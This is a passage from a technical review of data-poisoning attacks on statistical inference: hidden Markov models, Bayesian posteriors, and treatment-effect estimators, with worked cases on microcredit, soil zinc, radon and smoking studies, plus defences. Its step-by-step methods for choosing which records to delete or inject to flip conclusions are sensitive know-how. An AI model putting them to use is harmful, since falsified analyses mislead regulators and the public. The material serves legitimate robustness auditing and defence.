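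The paper assumes that the analyst takes no precautions and that the model's probabilities are fixed before the attack. It explicitly leaves out learning those probabilities from data, so its results concern corruption during inference and don't show how many false records it would take to poison the training set. If an analyst later refitted the model to the stored sequences, the same changes would become poisoning, but their effect could be quite different.

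### A model that resists wild readings

Some hidden Markov models keep learning as data arrive, so a false reading affects both the current conclusion and the model itself. An infinite hidden Markov model has no fixed number of states and creates a new one when the data don't fit any of the existing ones. Yiu, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model*, point out that a single outlier can distort what such a model has learned about an existing state or make it create a state that the real process doesn't have.

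To deal with the first problem, their method gives less weight to readings that are far from the prediction. If a reading is z standard deviations away, it multiplies the reading's log-likelihood by

1 / (1 + z²/c²)

where c is a constant the analyst chooses. With c = 3, a reading three standard deviations away has a weight of one half, and one 30 standard deviations away has a weight of about 0.01. Its pull on the estimate is roughly its distance times its weight, which peaks at z = c and then shrinks towards zero.

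Yiu and colleagues prove that this isn't enough. As an outlier gets more extreme, the model assigns a higher and higher probability to its belonging to a new state, because a new state starts with a broad prior that can fit almost any value. Their second measure is to group the readings into short batches and allow a change of state only between batches. The model then infers one state from all the readings in a batch, so the ordinary readings can counteract a single outlier.

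With both measures, they prove that an outlier's influence on the posterior is bounded, however extreme the outlier. They define influence as the difference between the posterior with the genuine reading and the posterior with the false one, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The proof requires bell-curve noise and readings that depend linearly on each state's parameters.

They compared typical errors in predicting the next reading:

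| Method | Simulated data | Electricity demand | Imbalance in share orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 101.7 | 0.57 | 0.620 |
| Weights only | 103.8 | 0.63 | 0.623 |
| Weights and batches | 46.1 | 0.47 | 0.616 |

The simulated data had three states, and random extreme values replaced about 1% of the readings. The first two methods created more than 30 false states. The full method found the right number, though it detected real state changes an average of 3.4 readings late. An infinite model fitted to the whole series had an error of only 2.9. The paper calls the full method's accuracy comparable, which the figures don't support, but a model fitted to the whole series has a large advantage over one that must predict as readings arrive.

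For the share orders, automatic tuning chose a batch size of one because the states can change quickly. A batch size of one disables the second measure, which removes the guarantee. An attacker who could influence the tuning data might try to make the tuning choose that size.

Yiu and colleagues consider failed sensors and faulty measurements, and they don't model an attacker or a budget. The bound holds for any value of the outlier, so it covers a single reading that an attacker chooses. But it only guarantees that the reading's influence is finite. It doesn't give the size of the worst possible change, and it doesn't cover a planned series of false readings over many batches.

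Such a series could do far more harm than one extreme reading. Suppose a state's average rests on 100 genuine readings, and c = 3. A false reading 1,000 standard deviations away moves the average by about 0.0001 standard deviations. An attacker who sends 100 readings, each three standard deviations above the current estimate, moves it by about 1.2 standard deviations, provided the model keeps assigning them to the same state. Otherwise, the model will probably create a new state for them, because batching is meant to accept runs of readings that agree with one another.

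## Bayesian inference: steering beliefs and decisions

An attacker who can't invent records may still be able to delete some and copy others, which is enough to change a Bayesian analyst's beliefs. Suppose an analyst wants to know a treatment's success rate θ and starts with a Beta(1,1) prior, under which every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After a successes and b failures, the posterior is Beta(a + 1, b + 1), with a mean of (a + 1)/(a + b + 2). If the analyst sees 60 successes in 100 trials, the mean is 61/102, or about 0.60, and the analyst is about 98% sure that the treatment works more than half the time.

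If an attacker deletes 15 of the successes, the mean falls to 46/87, or 0.53, and the analyst is only about 70% sure. Copying 15 of the failures instead does slightly more damage, lowering the mean to 61/117, or 0.52, because a failure lies further from the mean than a success. Only the copying is record injection, and it is the only one of the two attacks available to someone who can submit records but can't access the stored data.

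### Weighting the records

Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, developed this into an attack on almost any Bayesian model. The attacker chooses each record's weight wᵢ, the number of copies of it that the analyst receives, within the limits described earlier on total changes and on copies of any one record. The analyst, who doesn't suspect anything, then computes the weighted posterior

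π_w(θ) = π(θ) × p(x₁|θ)^w₁ × … × p(xₙ|θ)^wₙ / Z(w)

Here π(θ) is the prior, p(xᵢ|θ) is the likelihood of record i, and Z(w) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.

The attacker picks a target posterior π_A and looks for the weights that bring π_w closest to it. Carreau and colleagues measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π_A/π_w) under π_A, which is zero when the two distributions are identical.

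In the trials example, the attacker might choose the target Beta(51,51), which has a mean of 0.5. Deleting 20 successes would produce the right mean but a wider posterior than the target. Deleting 10 successes and copying 10 failures produces the target exactly. It also leaves 100 records in the file, so counting them won't reveal the change.

### Why posterior samples are enough

Leaving out terms that don't depend on the weights, the divergence is

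log Z(w) − Σ wᵢ E_A[log p(xᵢ|θ)]

where E_A is the average over the target. The sum is linear in the weights. The matrix of second derivatives of log Z(w) is the covariance matrix of the records' log-likelihoods under the weighted posterior, and a covariance matrix never gives negative curvature. The whole expression is therefore convex, or bowl-shaped. If the weights could be fractions, any local minimum would be the global one, whereas the gradient attacks on regressions and topic models can get stuck at a local optimum.

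The slope of the divergence with respect to wᵢ is a difference of two averages:

E_w[log p(xᵢ|θ)] − E_A[log p(xᵢ|θ)]

If the record fits the current posterior better than it fits the target, the slope is positive and the attacker should lower the record's weight. With a target of Beta(51,51), the slope starts at 0.18 for each success and −0.22 for each failure, so the attacker deletes successes and copies failures.

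An attacker can estimate both averages from samples. For most models, the posterior can't be calculated exactly, so analysts use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which generates a long series of parameter values that appear in proportion to their posterior probability. The attacker does the same for the current weighted posterior and for the target, averages each record's log-likelihood over each set of values, and subtracts one average from the other. The attacker needs neither Z(w), which is usually too hard to compute, nor a formula for the target. Carreau and colleagues chose this direction of the divergence because the reverse direction would require the target's density.

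The attacker adjusts the weights, draws new samples, repeats until the improvement is negligible, and then rounds the weights to whole numbers. Carreau and colleagues proved that the search approaches the best fractional weights, but their proof requires independent samples, among other conditions, and MCMC doesn't provide them. Rounding can undo some of the gain. In a simulated regression with 100 records, two of the methods that rely on rounding did worse once the budget passed 40. Another method avoids rounding by changing one record by one unit at a time.

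In the same simulation, noisy data were easier to attack. Ten changes had little effect when the records lay close to the line, but when the noise had a standard deviation of 1, ten changes cut the estimated slope from about 0.3 to about 0.05. The attacker can also target the analyst's confidence. Deleting or copying 25 records doubled the posterior standard deviation of the slope.

### Microcredit in Mexico and house prices in Boston

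Carreau and colleagues tested the attack on data from a randomised trial in Mexico, which measured whether access to microcredit (small loans) raised the profits of 16,560 businesses. The model compares the average profit of the two groups and assumes bell-curve noise. On the genuine data, the posterior for the effect has a mean of −4.71 dollars a fortnight and a standard deviation of 6.02, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −16.5 to 7.1. This estimate gives a policymaker no reason to expand the programme.

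After 20 deletions and copies (0.12% of the data), the mean was 6.28 and the interval ran from 0.02 to 12.43. The interval now barely excludes zero, so a policymaker using that test would conclude that microcredit raises profits.

To build the target, the researchers added a constant to the profit of every business in the microcredit group and refitted the model. With a constant of 100 and a budget of one deletion, the attack moved the mean only to −3.67. It left the most extreme business in place because deleting it would have lowered the estimated noise, which the target kept at its original level. When they raised the constant to 10,000, the attack deleted that business. The attack with 20 changes also used 10,000, so the attacker had to set an implausibly large target to produce a believable effect.

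The second real dataset has 404 records of house prices in Boston, each with 13 features. The attacker wants the number of rooms to look irrelevant to the price. The analyst uses a horseshoe prior, which pulls small coefficients towards zero and leaves large ones mostly alone. Thirty changes, about 7% of the data, lowered the coefficient for rooms from 3.2 to 0.8, and 50 changes brought it close to zero. The attack removed expensive homes with many rooms and cheap ones with few, and copied an outlier with many rooms and a middling price. The coefficient for the age of the houses hardly changed, because the attacker's target kept it the same.

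The attack on the Boston data needed a share of the records about 60 times as large as the attack on the microcredit data did. Even before the attack, the microcredit data did not support a firm conclusion, because the estimate was less than one standard deviation from zero. In the Boston data, by contrast, homes with more rooms clearly tend to have higher prices.

### Aiming at a few quantities

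An attacker who only wants to change one coefficient shouldn't have to specify a target for everything else. Naveiro and colleagues removed this requirement by replacing the divergence with the maximum mean discrepancy, the largest difference between two distributions' averages over a chosen class of functions. In the simplest version, the attacker lists the quantities of interest h₁, …, hₘ and a desired average tⱼ for each, and minimises

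Σ (E_w[hⱼ(θ)] − tⱼ)²

To do this, the attacker needs to know how each record affects a posterior average. The answer is a covariance:

∂E_w[h(θ)]/∂wᵢ = Cov_w(h(θ), log p(xᵢ|θ))

Increasing a record's weight raises the average of h if the parameter values that make the record likely also tend to give a high h. The slope of the whole objective is twice the sum of these covariances, each multiplied by the current error in the corresponding average. The attacker can again estimate both the covariances and the errors from posterior samples.

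For the success rate in the trials example, the covariance is 0.0039 for a success and −0.0059 for a failure. Deleting 15 successes should therefore lower the mean by 15 × 0.0039, or about 0.06, to 0.54. The true result is 0.53, slightly lower because each deletion makes the remaining records more influential. An attacker who plans many changes should therefore recalculate the covariances along the way.

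This objective is generally not convex. Naveiro and colleagues prove only that the search approaches a point where small changes no longer improve the objective. With a fixed number of samples per step, this result holds only approximately.

An attack may also move quantities that the attacker did not target. In a simulated regression with 200 records and two strongly correlated features, the attacker wanted to lower the first coefficient from about 2 to 0. The attack succeeded with 100 changes, but the second coefficient rose from −0.8 to about 0.7. An attack that set targets for both coefficients kept the second near −0.6 but lowered the first only to 0.5. When two features rise and fall together, the data mostly determine their combined effect, so shifting the effect from one to the other is easier than changing one alone.

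Decisions fit the same method, since the attacker only has to change which action has the highest expected benefit, or utility. If the attacker wants action A, the gap for any other action k is

gₖ(θ) = u(k, θ) − u(A, θ)

where u is the utility. The decision maker will choose A if the posterior average of every gap is negative. These averages are ordinary posterior quantities, so the attacker can target them directly. Naveiro and colleagues set the target slightly below zero, at −γ. If the objective falls below γ², every gap must be negative and the attack has succeeded.

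### Deleting 20 soil samples

Naveiro and colleagues tested the attack on a survey of 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse. The analyst wants to know whether places that flood often have more zinc in the soil, after allowing for distance from the river, elevation, organic matter and location. On the genuine data, the coefficient for frequent flooding is 0.42, with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.66. A regulator might use this result to restrict building on the flood plain, so a developer would have a motive to hide it.

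Deleting 20 samples, 13% of the data, lowered the coefficient to 0.05, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.30. This was one of the most effective runs, but deleting that much data requires extensive access. The deleted samples came from all along the river and from both frequently and rarely flooded places, so the attack would leave no obvious gap on the map.

A simpler attack ranks the samples by how strongly each one supports the link with flooding in the original fit, then deletes the top 20. This lowered the posterior median only to 0.27 and left the interval above zero. Only eight of those samples were among the 20 that the optimised attack chose. Deleting one sample changes how much the others matter, particularly in a spatial model, where neighbouring samples carry some of the same information.

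### Seven homes and a remediation decision

The radon case uses data from 919 homes in the 85 counties of Minnesota. Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, and a regulator must decide whether a new home in Lake County needs work to lower its radon level, at a cost of 2,000. Naveiro and colleagues set the health cost of doing nothing at 700 per picocurie per litre, up to a cap of 50,000. On the genuine data, the expected health cost is about 2,188, so the regulator orders the work.

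The attacker is a developer who wants to avoid this. To make the attack harder to notice, Naveiro and colleagues allowed the attacker to delete only homes outside Lake County. Deleting six homes made the two costs equal. Deleting seven, across five counties, lowered the expected health cost to 1,976 and reversed the decision.

Homes elsewhere affect the answer because the model uses partial pooling. Many counties have too few measurements for a reliable estimate of their own, so the model combines each county's data with a statewide trend based on the uranium in the soil. With the trend and the variances held fixed, the weight on a county's own n homes is

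n / (n + σ_y²/σ_α²)

where σ_y is the spread of homes within a county and σ_α is the spread of counties around the trend, both on a logarithmic scale. Suppose these are 0.8 and 0.2. A county with four homes then gets a weight of 4/(4 + 16), or 20%, on its own data, and the other 80% comes from a trend that depends mostly on homes in other counties. An attacker who shifts the trend therefore shifts the estimate for a county whose records are untouched.

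The deletions lowered the predicted level for Lake County, which reduced the expected cost by about 173, and lowered the estimated spread between homes, which reduced it by about 46 more. The spread matters because the regulator averages the radon level itself, not its logarithm, so rare high readings add a lot to the expected cost. Two of the deleted homes, in Carver County, had low radon levels. Deleting them raised the expected cost in Carver, so it presumably helped the attacker by reducing the spread or changing the uranium trend.

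The researchers chose Lake County because the decision there was close. Under the genuine posterior, leaving the home untreated costs an expected 188 more than treating it but saves the developer 2,000. This pattern is probably common. Near-ties are the easiest decisions to reverse, and reversing one costs the decision maker little on average, but it may be worth a great deal to whoever would have to pay for the other option. If a rule applied to thousands of homes, these small losses would add up.

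### How few dropped records reverse a conclusion

Economists and statisticians were already asking a similar question without an attacker in mind. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) asked how small a share of the records someone would have to drop to reverse a study's conclusion. Trying every subset is impractical because a dataset of 400 records has about a billion subsets of four, and at one second per refit the search would take 33 years.

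The approximation scores each record by its influence on the estimate. The analyst drops the most influential records until the predicted change is large enough to reverse the conclusion, then refits the model once to check.

They applied it to the same Mexican trial, using least squares. The estimated effect was −4.55 with a standard error of 5.88. Dropping one household changed the estimate to 0.40 and cut the standard error to 3.19, so that household alone accounted for about 70% of the estimated variance. Dropping 15 gave 7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a significant benefit. A method meant for checking studies thus produced a stronger false result with 15 changes than the attack of Carreau and colleagues did with 20, though the attack had a harder task because it tried to match an entire posterior instead of moving one coefficient.

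Broderick and colleagues show that fragility depends mainly on a signal-to-noise ratio. By their approximation, dropping a share α of the records can reverse an estimate's sign if

|estimate| / (standard error × √N) ≤ T(α)

N is the number of records, and T(α) depends on how the influence scores are distributed. At α = 1%, T is about 0.027 for a bell curve and at most 0.1 for any distribution. An estimate five standard errors from zero has a ratio of 0.05 with 10,000 records, so dropping 1% of them shouldn't reverse it. With 100,000 records the ratio is 0.016, and dropping 1% is enough to reverse the estimate. As with the false records at the clinic, the damage from losing a fixed share of the records doesn't shrink as data accumulate, although standard errors do.

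The share of records that must be dropped to change a result varies widely between studies. In a study of about 22,000 people in Oregon, where a lottery offered some of them public health insurance, dropping roughly 0.5% of the records reversed the sign of most of the estimated health benefits. For one outcome, dropping ten records was enough to make the effect statistically insignificant. In a Mexican study of cash payments to poor families, reversing the last of three estimates of the effect on the families' spending required dropping 6.6% of the records.

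A finding of "no significant effect" is always fragile in a large enough sample, because the estimate only has to move about two standard errors to become significant. The microcredit result is such a finding, so it makes a dramatic demonstration but is little guide to how hard it would be to overturn a well-supported effect.

One objection to the measure is that it may lead readers to reject sound research. Anyone who can choose which records to drop after seeing the outcomes can reverse many true findings, and records rarely go missing in the most damaging way. Broderick and colleagues acknowledge that a correct model with no outliers can fail the test. They advise against discarding results that fail, and suggest treating them as less likely to hold in somewhat different populations. The objection is much weaker when the concern is poisoning, because an attacker does choose the most damaging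 records.

For a defender, the bigger problem is that the measure can't certify that a conclusion is sound. If the refit confirms the reversal, the conclusion is certainly fragile, but if the approximation finds no small set of records, one may still exist. Broderick and colleagues prove a limit on the approximation's error but don't expect its constants to be useful in practice. In one model, they dropped the 0.5% of records that should have lowered a measure of how much the effect of microcredit varies between countries, and it rose instead. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which applies the measure to gene activity in cells, points out that the approximation is best when the dropped set is small, which is also when an analyst has most reason to worry.

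The original measure didn't cover posteriors sampled by MCMC. Nguyen, Giordano and colleagues (2024) extended it to these posteriors in *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal*, using posterior covariances that an analyst can estimate from samples already drawn. They also resampled these draws to estimate how much of a score is random error. The extended measure was accurate for simple models such as linear regression but gave mixed results for hierarchical models, the type used in the radon case.

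Naveiro and colleagues note that their simplest attack is essentially this measure when it can only delete records and targets a single average. It ranks the records once and deletes those at the top. On the Meuse data, it failed to bring the flooding coefficient to zero even with 40 deletions. Of the three methods that kept recalculating, two came close with 20 deletions and the third needed 30. An analyst who relies on a single ranking could therefore greatly overestimate how many deletions a conclusion can withstand.

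### Who could carry out such an attack

All these attacks are white-box, so the attacker's knowledge must include the prior and, for an attack on a decision, the utilities. The attacker must also be able to change the file before the analyst uses it. Few outsiders have this access, but a data manager or a member of the research team might, and could perhaps pass off a few deletions as routine cleaning.

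The exact prior is the least important thing for an attacker to know. Carreau and colleagues designed attacks on the Boston housing data under one prior and tested them on analysts who used another. With 30 changes to the data, the coefficient for number of rooms still fell from above 3 to between 0.5 and 0.9.

An outsider who can only inject copies would find it harder to make the microcredit estimate significant. The 15 deletions that Broderick and colleagues found worked partly by removing households that made the estimate uncertain. Copies would leave those households in the data, so the standard error would stay near 5.88 and the estimate would have to rise to about 11.5 to be significant, rather than the 7.03 that was enough after the deletions.

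### Defences

The simplest defence against copying is to remove duplicates, but genuine records can also be identical. The trials example has only two kinds of record, so removing duplicates would leave one success and one failure and throw away everything the analyst had learned. In the microcredit model, a record contains only a profit and a group, so all the businesses in a group that made no profit look the same. An attacker could also alter each copy slightly. Carreau and colleagues point out that removing duplicates doesn't address deletions, which are harder to detect.

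A strong prior limits how far the data can move the posterior. Carreau and colleagues gave the coefficient for rooms a prior with a mean of 3.0 and a variance of 0.01. The attacks then lowered the coefficient to between 1.4 and 1.6, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 under weaker priors. A variance of 0.1 offered much less protection. But the prior's mean was already close to the right answer, and an analyst who knows the answer this precisely has little need of the data. A strong prior centred on the wrong value would limit the influence of genuine data just as much.

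Another option is a likelihood with heavier tails than the bell curve, such as Student's t distribution. Extreme records then have less influence, so injecting copies of them does less harm. An attacker can still succeed by deleting genuine records. Broderick and colleagues tested a Bayesian model that allows for very large profits and losses, fitted to seven microcredit trials with about 35,000 households in total. Dropping nine households made the estimated effect on positive profits insignificant, and dropping 74 reversed its sign. These conclusions were fragile mainly because the effect was small compared with the noise, a problem that heavy tails don't address.

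A tempered likelihood raises every record's likelihood to a power below one, so the analyst learns more slowly. With a power of one half, 60 successes and 40 failures count as 30 and 20. Deleting 15 successes still moves the mean from 0.60 to 0.53, because tempering shrinks the genuine and the manipulated evidence alike. Tempering does make the analyst more cautious, who on the genuine data would be 92% sure that the treatment works more than half the time, instead of 98%. That could prevent some hasty decisions, but it would also delay sound ones.

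A more specifically Bayesian defence includes the attacker in the model. The analyst assigns probabilities to the ways someone might have altered the data, works out what the genuine data would have been in each case, and averages the resulting posteriors. Naveiro and colleagues report that existing defences of this kind deal with evasion, not poisoning. They suggest using attacks like their own to extend these defences, but nobody appears to have tested this yet.

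The trials example suggests why it may be difficult. Suppose the analyst starts with a 30% suspicion that someone has deleted 15 successes, then receives 45 successes and 40 failures. If trials of 85 and 100 patients were equally plausible, the data barely change this probability, which falls to 27%. The averaged posterior has a mean of 0.55, between the 0.53 from the poisoned data and the 0.60 from the genuine data. Almost all of the correction comes from the analyst's initial suspicion, so a wrong guess about the attacker would bias the result even if nobody had touched the data.

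Better records would help more than a better model here. An analyst who knows that 100 trials took place would notice that 15 are missing. If the attacker instead deletes ten successes and copies ten failures, the total stays the same, but a separate list of numbered trials would expose the change. Ten numbers on the list would be missing from the data, and the copies would either repeat existing numbers or have numbers that aren't on the list.

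## Treatment effects estimated from pooled records

An outsider who can submit records to a study, but can't alter or delete anyone else's, may still be able to change its conclusion. For treatment studies that pool records, Kim proposes an audit in which the analyst runs this attack in advance to see how far added records could move the result. The audit is similar to the measure that tests a conclusion by dropping records, except that it adds them.

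### How one patient comes to stand for fifty

Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. The average treatment effect is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over the population. The analyst sees only one of these outcomes for each patient. Directly comparing treated and untreated patients would be misleading if, for example, doctors mostly gave the treatment to younger people.

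The augmented inverse-probability-weighted (AIPW) estimator corrects for this by combining two kinds of fitted model. The propensity score e(X) is the probability that a patient with characteristics X receives the treatment. The outcome models μ₁(X) and μ₀(X) predict the outcome with and without it. Every record then gets a score,

φ = μ₁(X) − μ₀(X) + [A/e(X)]·(Y − μ₁(X)) − [(1 − A)/(1 − e(X))]·(Y − μ₀(X))

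where Y is the outcome and A is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest. The estimate is the average score. It is valid only if X includes everything that influences both the treatment and the outcome.

The first two terms give the predicted benefit for the patient. The remaining terms correct that prediction using the gap between the actual and predicted outcomes, divided by the probability of the treatment the patient received. If one in 50 patients over age 80 gets the drug, the gap for a treated patient is multiplied by 50, because that patient also represents the 49 who did not get it.

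Suppose a study of 1,000 patients measures health on a scale from 0 to 100 and estimates that a drug adds 5 points. Only 1 in 50 patients over 80 took the drug, so each treated patient in that group has a weight of 50. For this group, the models predict an outcome of 60 with the drug and 55 without it. An attacker adds a record of a treated patient over 80 with an outcome of 40. The record's score is 5 + 50 × (40 − 60), or −995, so with the fitted models held fixed, the estimate falls by 1.0. Six such records would reverse its sign. If half the patients over 80 had taken the drug, the weight would be 2 and one such record would lower the estimate by only 0.04. An outcome of 40 may be ordinary for these patients, but the record has a large effect because so few of them are treated.

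Statisticians knew about this weakness long before anyone considered attackers. *Comment* (Robins, Sued and colleagues, 2007) discusses the closely related problem of missing responses, where each observed response is weighted by one divided by its probability of being observed. In one of 1,000 simulated samples of 1,000 records, a record had an estimated probability below 1/17,000. If the quantity being estimated had been a proportion, which can't exceed 1, that record could have pushed the simplest weighted estimate above 17.

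Robins and colleagues recommend "bounded" doubly robust estimators, which can't produce impossible values. One way to bound a weighted average is to divide by the sum of the weights, but this wouldn't stop an attacker. If the other weights add up to about 1,000, a record with a weight of 17,000 has 94% of the total, so the estimate stays within the possible range but depends almost entirely on that record.

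### Why double robustness gives no protection

AIPW is one of the doubly robust methods mentioned earlier, which can still work when one model is wrong. If the outcome models are right, genuine outcomes match the predictions on average, so the corrections average zero whatever the weights. If the propensity model is right, the weighted corrections cancel the outcome models' errors on average.

Both arguments rely on averaging over records drawn from the population, and an attacker's records do not come from it. In the example, even if both models are exactly right for patients over 80, the false record still combines a gap of −20 with a weight of 50, and no genuine record cancels it.

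### Finding the worst records to add

Kim's white-box attacker chooses from a finite list of plausible records. In the experiments, each real patient's characteristics yield four candidates, two treated and two untreated, with outcomes near the bottom or top of the usual range (the 1st and 99th percentiles of the gaps between actual and predicted outcomes). A study of 1,500 patients therefore gives 6,000 candidates, but the attacker may use only one of the four for each patient profile. The analyst can also limit the number of records from each contributor, each site and the whole network.

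With the fitted models held fixed, each candidate has a known gain, which is how far its score lies from the current estimate in the attacker's direction. Adding k records to n genuine ones moves the estimate by the sum of their gains divided by n + k. To find the worst set, the analyst sorts the candidates from largest gain to smallest and goes down the list, accepting each one that doesn't break a limit. Kim proved that the first k records accepted are the worst possible k. A single pass therefore gives the worst case for every k, and the number of records needed to bring the estimate to zero or past any other threshold.

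The proof requires the limits to be nested, so that any two groups either share no records or one contains the other. Suppose instead that the limits are one record per site and one per month. The candidate with the largest gain, 10, comes from site 1 in January. Two others, each with a gain of 9, come from site 1 in February and site 2 in January. The rule accepts the first and must then reject the other two, although together they would have given a total gain of 18.

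### What refitting does to the attack

An analyst who receives new records will normally refit the models, which weakens the attack. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients are over 80, two of them took the drug, and the analyst models each age group separately. After the attacker adds five treated patients over 80 with outcomes of 40, seven of the 105 patients in that group have taken the drug, so the weight drops from 50 to 15. The group's predicted outcome with the drug drops from 60 to 45.7. The overall estimate falls by 1.5 points, compared with 5.0 if the models aren't refitted. Adding more copies of these records has little further effect because the prediction can't go below 40.

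Kim illustrates the difference with a small simulation in which the true effect is 0.5 and the probability of treatment is a logistic function of one characteristic X, 1/(1 + e^(−2.5X)). A treated patient has a weight of 13 at X = −1 and 149 at X = −2. Two added records make the estimate negative when the models are fixed, compared with four when they are refitted.

Refitting the models separately for every candidate would be slow, so Kim approximates the effect by adding a second term to a record's direct contribution:

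total influence of record z = [φ(z) − estimate] + qᵀH⁻¹U(z)

U(z) is the record's pull on the coefficients of the fitted models. H, the curvature of the models' loss, converts that pull into a change in the coefficients, and q is the rate at which the estimate changes with them. After solving one set of linear equations, the analyst can score every candidate record. In 337 tests that each added one record, accounting for the refit in this way reduced the typical prediction error by 30% compared with ignoring it. The approximation gets worse as the attack grows, so Kim uses it only to choose the records, then adds them and refits the models to measure the real effect.

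### Fifteen records in 1,500

The main simulations use 1,500 records with eight characteristics and a true effect of 0.5. They vary the overlap, the extent to which similar patients include both treated and untreated people. For a treated patient who was unlikely to get the treatment (two standard deviations below average on the scale that determines it), the weight is about 5 under good overlap, 17 under moderate overlap and 105 under poor overlap. These are the median falls in the estimate after the attacker adds 1%, or 15 records, and the analyst refits:

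| | Good overlap | Moderate overlap | Poor overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 0.113 | 0.413 | 1.761 |
| Outcome model wrong | 0.168 | 0.578 | 2.477 |
| Propensity model wrong | 0.097 | 0.256 | 0.736 |
| Random records, both models right | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.001 |

When overlap is poor, 15 chosen records move the estimate by more than three times the true effect, even though both models have the right form. The damage is smaller when the propensity model is wrong, probably because that model leaves out part of what determines treatment and so produces less extreme weights. An analyst who tested the study by adding random records would see the estimate barely move and might wrongly conclude that the study was safe.

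Repeating the single worst record works well only for very small attacks. Under moderate overlap, with a budget of 0.5%, copies of one record moved the estimate by 0.368 and varied records moved it by 0.352. The shifts were 0.277 and 0.452 at 2%, and 0.247 and 0.507 at 5%. Copies all pull the models in the same direction, and as more are added, the refit absorbs most of their effect. With varied records, an attack can exploit many rare kinds of patient at once. A check for duplicates would therefore stop only the weaker form of the larger attacks.

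The fixed-model calculation is exact for an analyst who never refits, but it can greatly overstate the danger for one who refits. At 5%, it gives a worst case of 2.248, more than four times the movement the varied records caused.

### Smoking, weight gain and a benchmark

Kim also audited a study of 1,566 people that estimates how much weight people gain over ten years if they stop smoking. The original estimate is 3.40 kg with a standard error of 0.44. Sixteen added records lowered it by 1.34 kg or raised it by 1.48 kg, about three standard errors either way. At a budget of 2%, the estimate fell by 2.02 kg or rose by 2.22 kg.

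Someone who wanted to deny that stopping smoking leads to weight gain would need far more records than someone who wanted to exaggerate or understate the amount. After the 2% attack, the estimate was still 1.38 kg, about three of the original standard errors above zero. Even a 5% attack, or 78 records, left it at about 0.04 kg.

A benchmark from the 2016 Atlantic Causal Inference Conference combines 4,802 real patient profiles with simulated treatments and outcomes. Varied records again did more harm than copies of one record. At an injection rate of 2%, varied records moved the estimate by a median of 0.647 across ten versions of the data, while copies moved it by 0.242.

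### Capping the weights

The most direct defence is to cap the weights by replacing any 1/e(X) above a maximum M with M. With a cap of 5, the false patient in the first example would lower the estimate by 0.1 instead of 1.0.

The cap also weakens the correction for genuine errors in the outcome model, which is part of the protection that double robustness is meant to provide. Suppose the model predicts an outcome of 60 for patients over 80 if they are treated, the true value is 50, and only 2% of patients over 80 take the drug. With the full weight of 50, the average correction is 0.02 × 50 × (−10) = −10, which brings the estimate to the true value. With the weight capped at 5, the correction is only −1 and the estimate for this group is 59.

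Kim tested caps under poor overlap with 2% added records. The typical error of the attacked estimate fell from 1.369 with no cap to 0.576 with a cap of 20, 0.266 with a cap of 5 and 0.225 with a cap of 3. The error without an attack also fell slightly, from 0.070 to 0.062 at the tightest cap. The outcome model was correct in these simulations, so there was no model error for the caps to leave uncorrected. Kim warns that the result may not hold when the model is wrong. In the smoking study, a cap of 5 barely changed the original estimate, but 16 records could still move it by 1.12 to 1.21 kg.

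A cap also makes it possible to prove a limit on the refitted estimate. For any k records from the catalogue,

movement ≤ (worst case with fixed models) + [k/(n + k)] × L × B/λ

B is the strongest pull any candidate exerts on the fitted models, and λ is a lower limit on the curvature of their loss, so B/λ limits how far the coefficients can shift. L limits how fast a record's score can change with the coefficients. The bound holds for every attack that draws on the catalogue and stays within the contribution limits, provided the models are stable in the sense the proof requires.

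The bound held in all 750 tests, but even at its tightest it was about 10,000 times the typical movement in the estimate. For an attack that moves an estimate by 0.2, a bound of around 2,000 is too large to be useful. Kim proposes choosing the loosest cap for which the bound rules out a changed decision, but a bound this large would rarely rule one out. The total-influence approximation was much better for comparing caps. Across 18 combinations of cap and overlap, the errors it predicted had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the errors the attacks caused.

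Another defence reduces the influence of extreme outcomes instead of extreme weights. In *Outlier-Resistant Estimators for Average Treatment Effect in Causal Inference*, Harada and Fujisawa (2021) multiply each record's weight by a factor that shrinks as its outcome moves away from the centre. With a bell-curve factor raised to the power 0.5, a record whose outcome is five standard deviations out keeps about 0.2% of its weight. If the centre is 60 and the standard deviation is 15, a record with an outcome of 40 keeps 64%, so the false patient's weight would drop only from 50 to 32. Harada and Fujisawa assume that only the outcomes are contaminated and that false ones lie far from the genuine data. An attacker who chooses plausible outcomes for rarely treated patients violates the second assumption.

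### Limits on each source

To test limits on contributors, Kim simulated networks of eight sites with 20 contributors each and ten records per contributor. The attacker had a budget of 5%, or 80 records, and could use every site. The analyst could impose four sets of limits:

| Limits | Movement, fixed models | Movement after refitting | Largest site's share of false records |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record per patient profile | 4.47 | 0.605 | 37% |
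| Also 32 records in total | 2.62 | 0.578 | 20% |
| Also four per site | 1.84 | 0.558 | 12.5% |
| Also one per contributor | 1.79 | 0.552 | 12.5% |

The strictest limits reduced the movement by 60% with fixed models but by only 9% after refitting. Cutting the number of records from as many as 80 to 32 made little difference, because the later records added little to the attack.

These figures probably understate the value of limits on sites, since few attackers could submit records through all eight. The experiment didn't test an attacker who had infiltrated only one hospital, who could add all 80 records there under the first set of limits but only four under the third.

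Two episodes from the COVID-19 pandemic involved whole datasets of doubtful origin. In May 2020, *The Lancet* published an analysis of hydroxychloroquine that used a multinational registry run by the company Surgisphere. According to CIDRAP's *Authors retract controversial hydroxychloroquine study*, the analysis's safety findings led the World Health Organization to pause recruitment to part of a trial, which resumed after a monitoring board found no safety concerns. Surgisphere then refused to give independent reviewers the full dataset, and three of the authors withdrew the paper. They wrote in *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* (Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel, 2020) that they could no longer vouch for the data, but they did not show that anyone had poisoned it.

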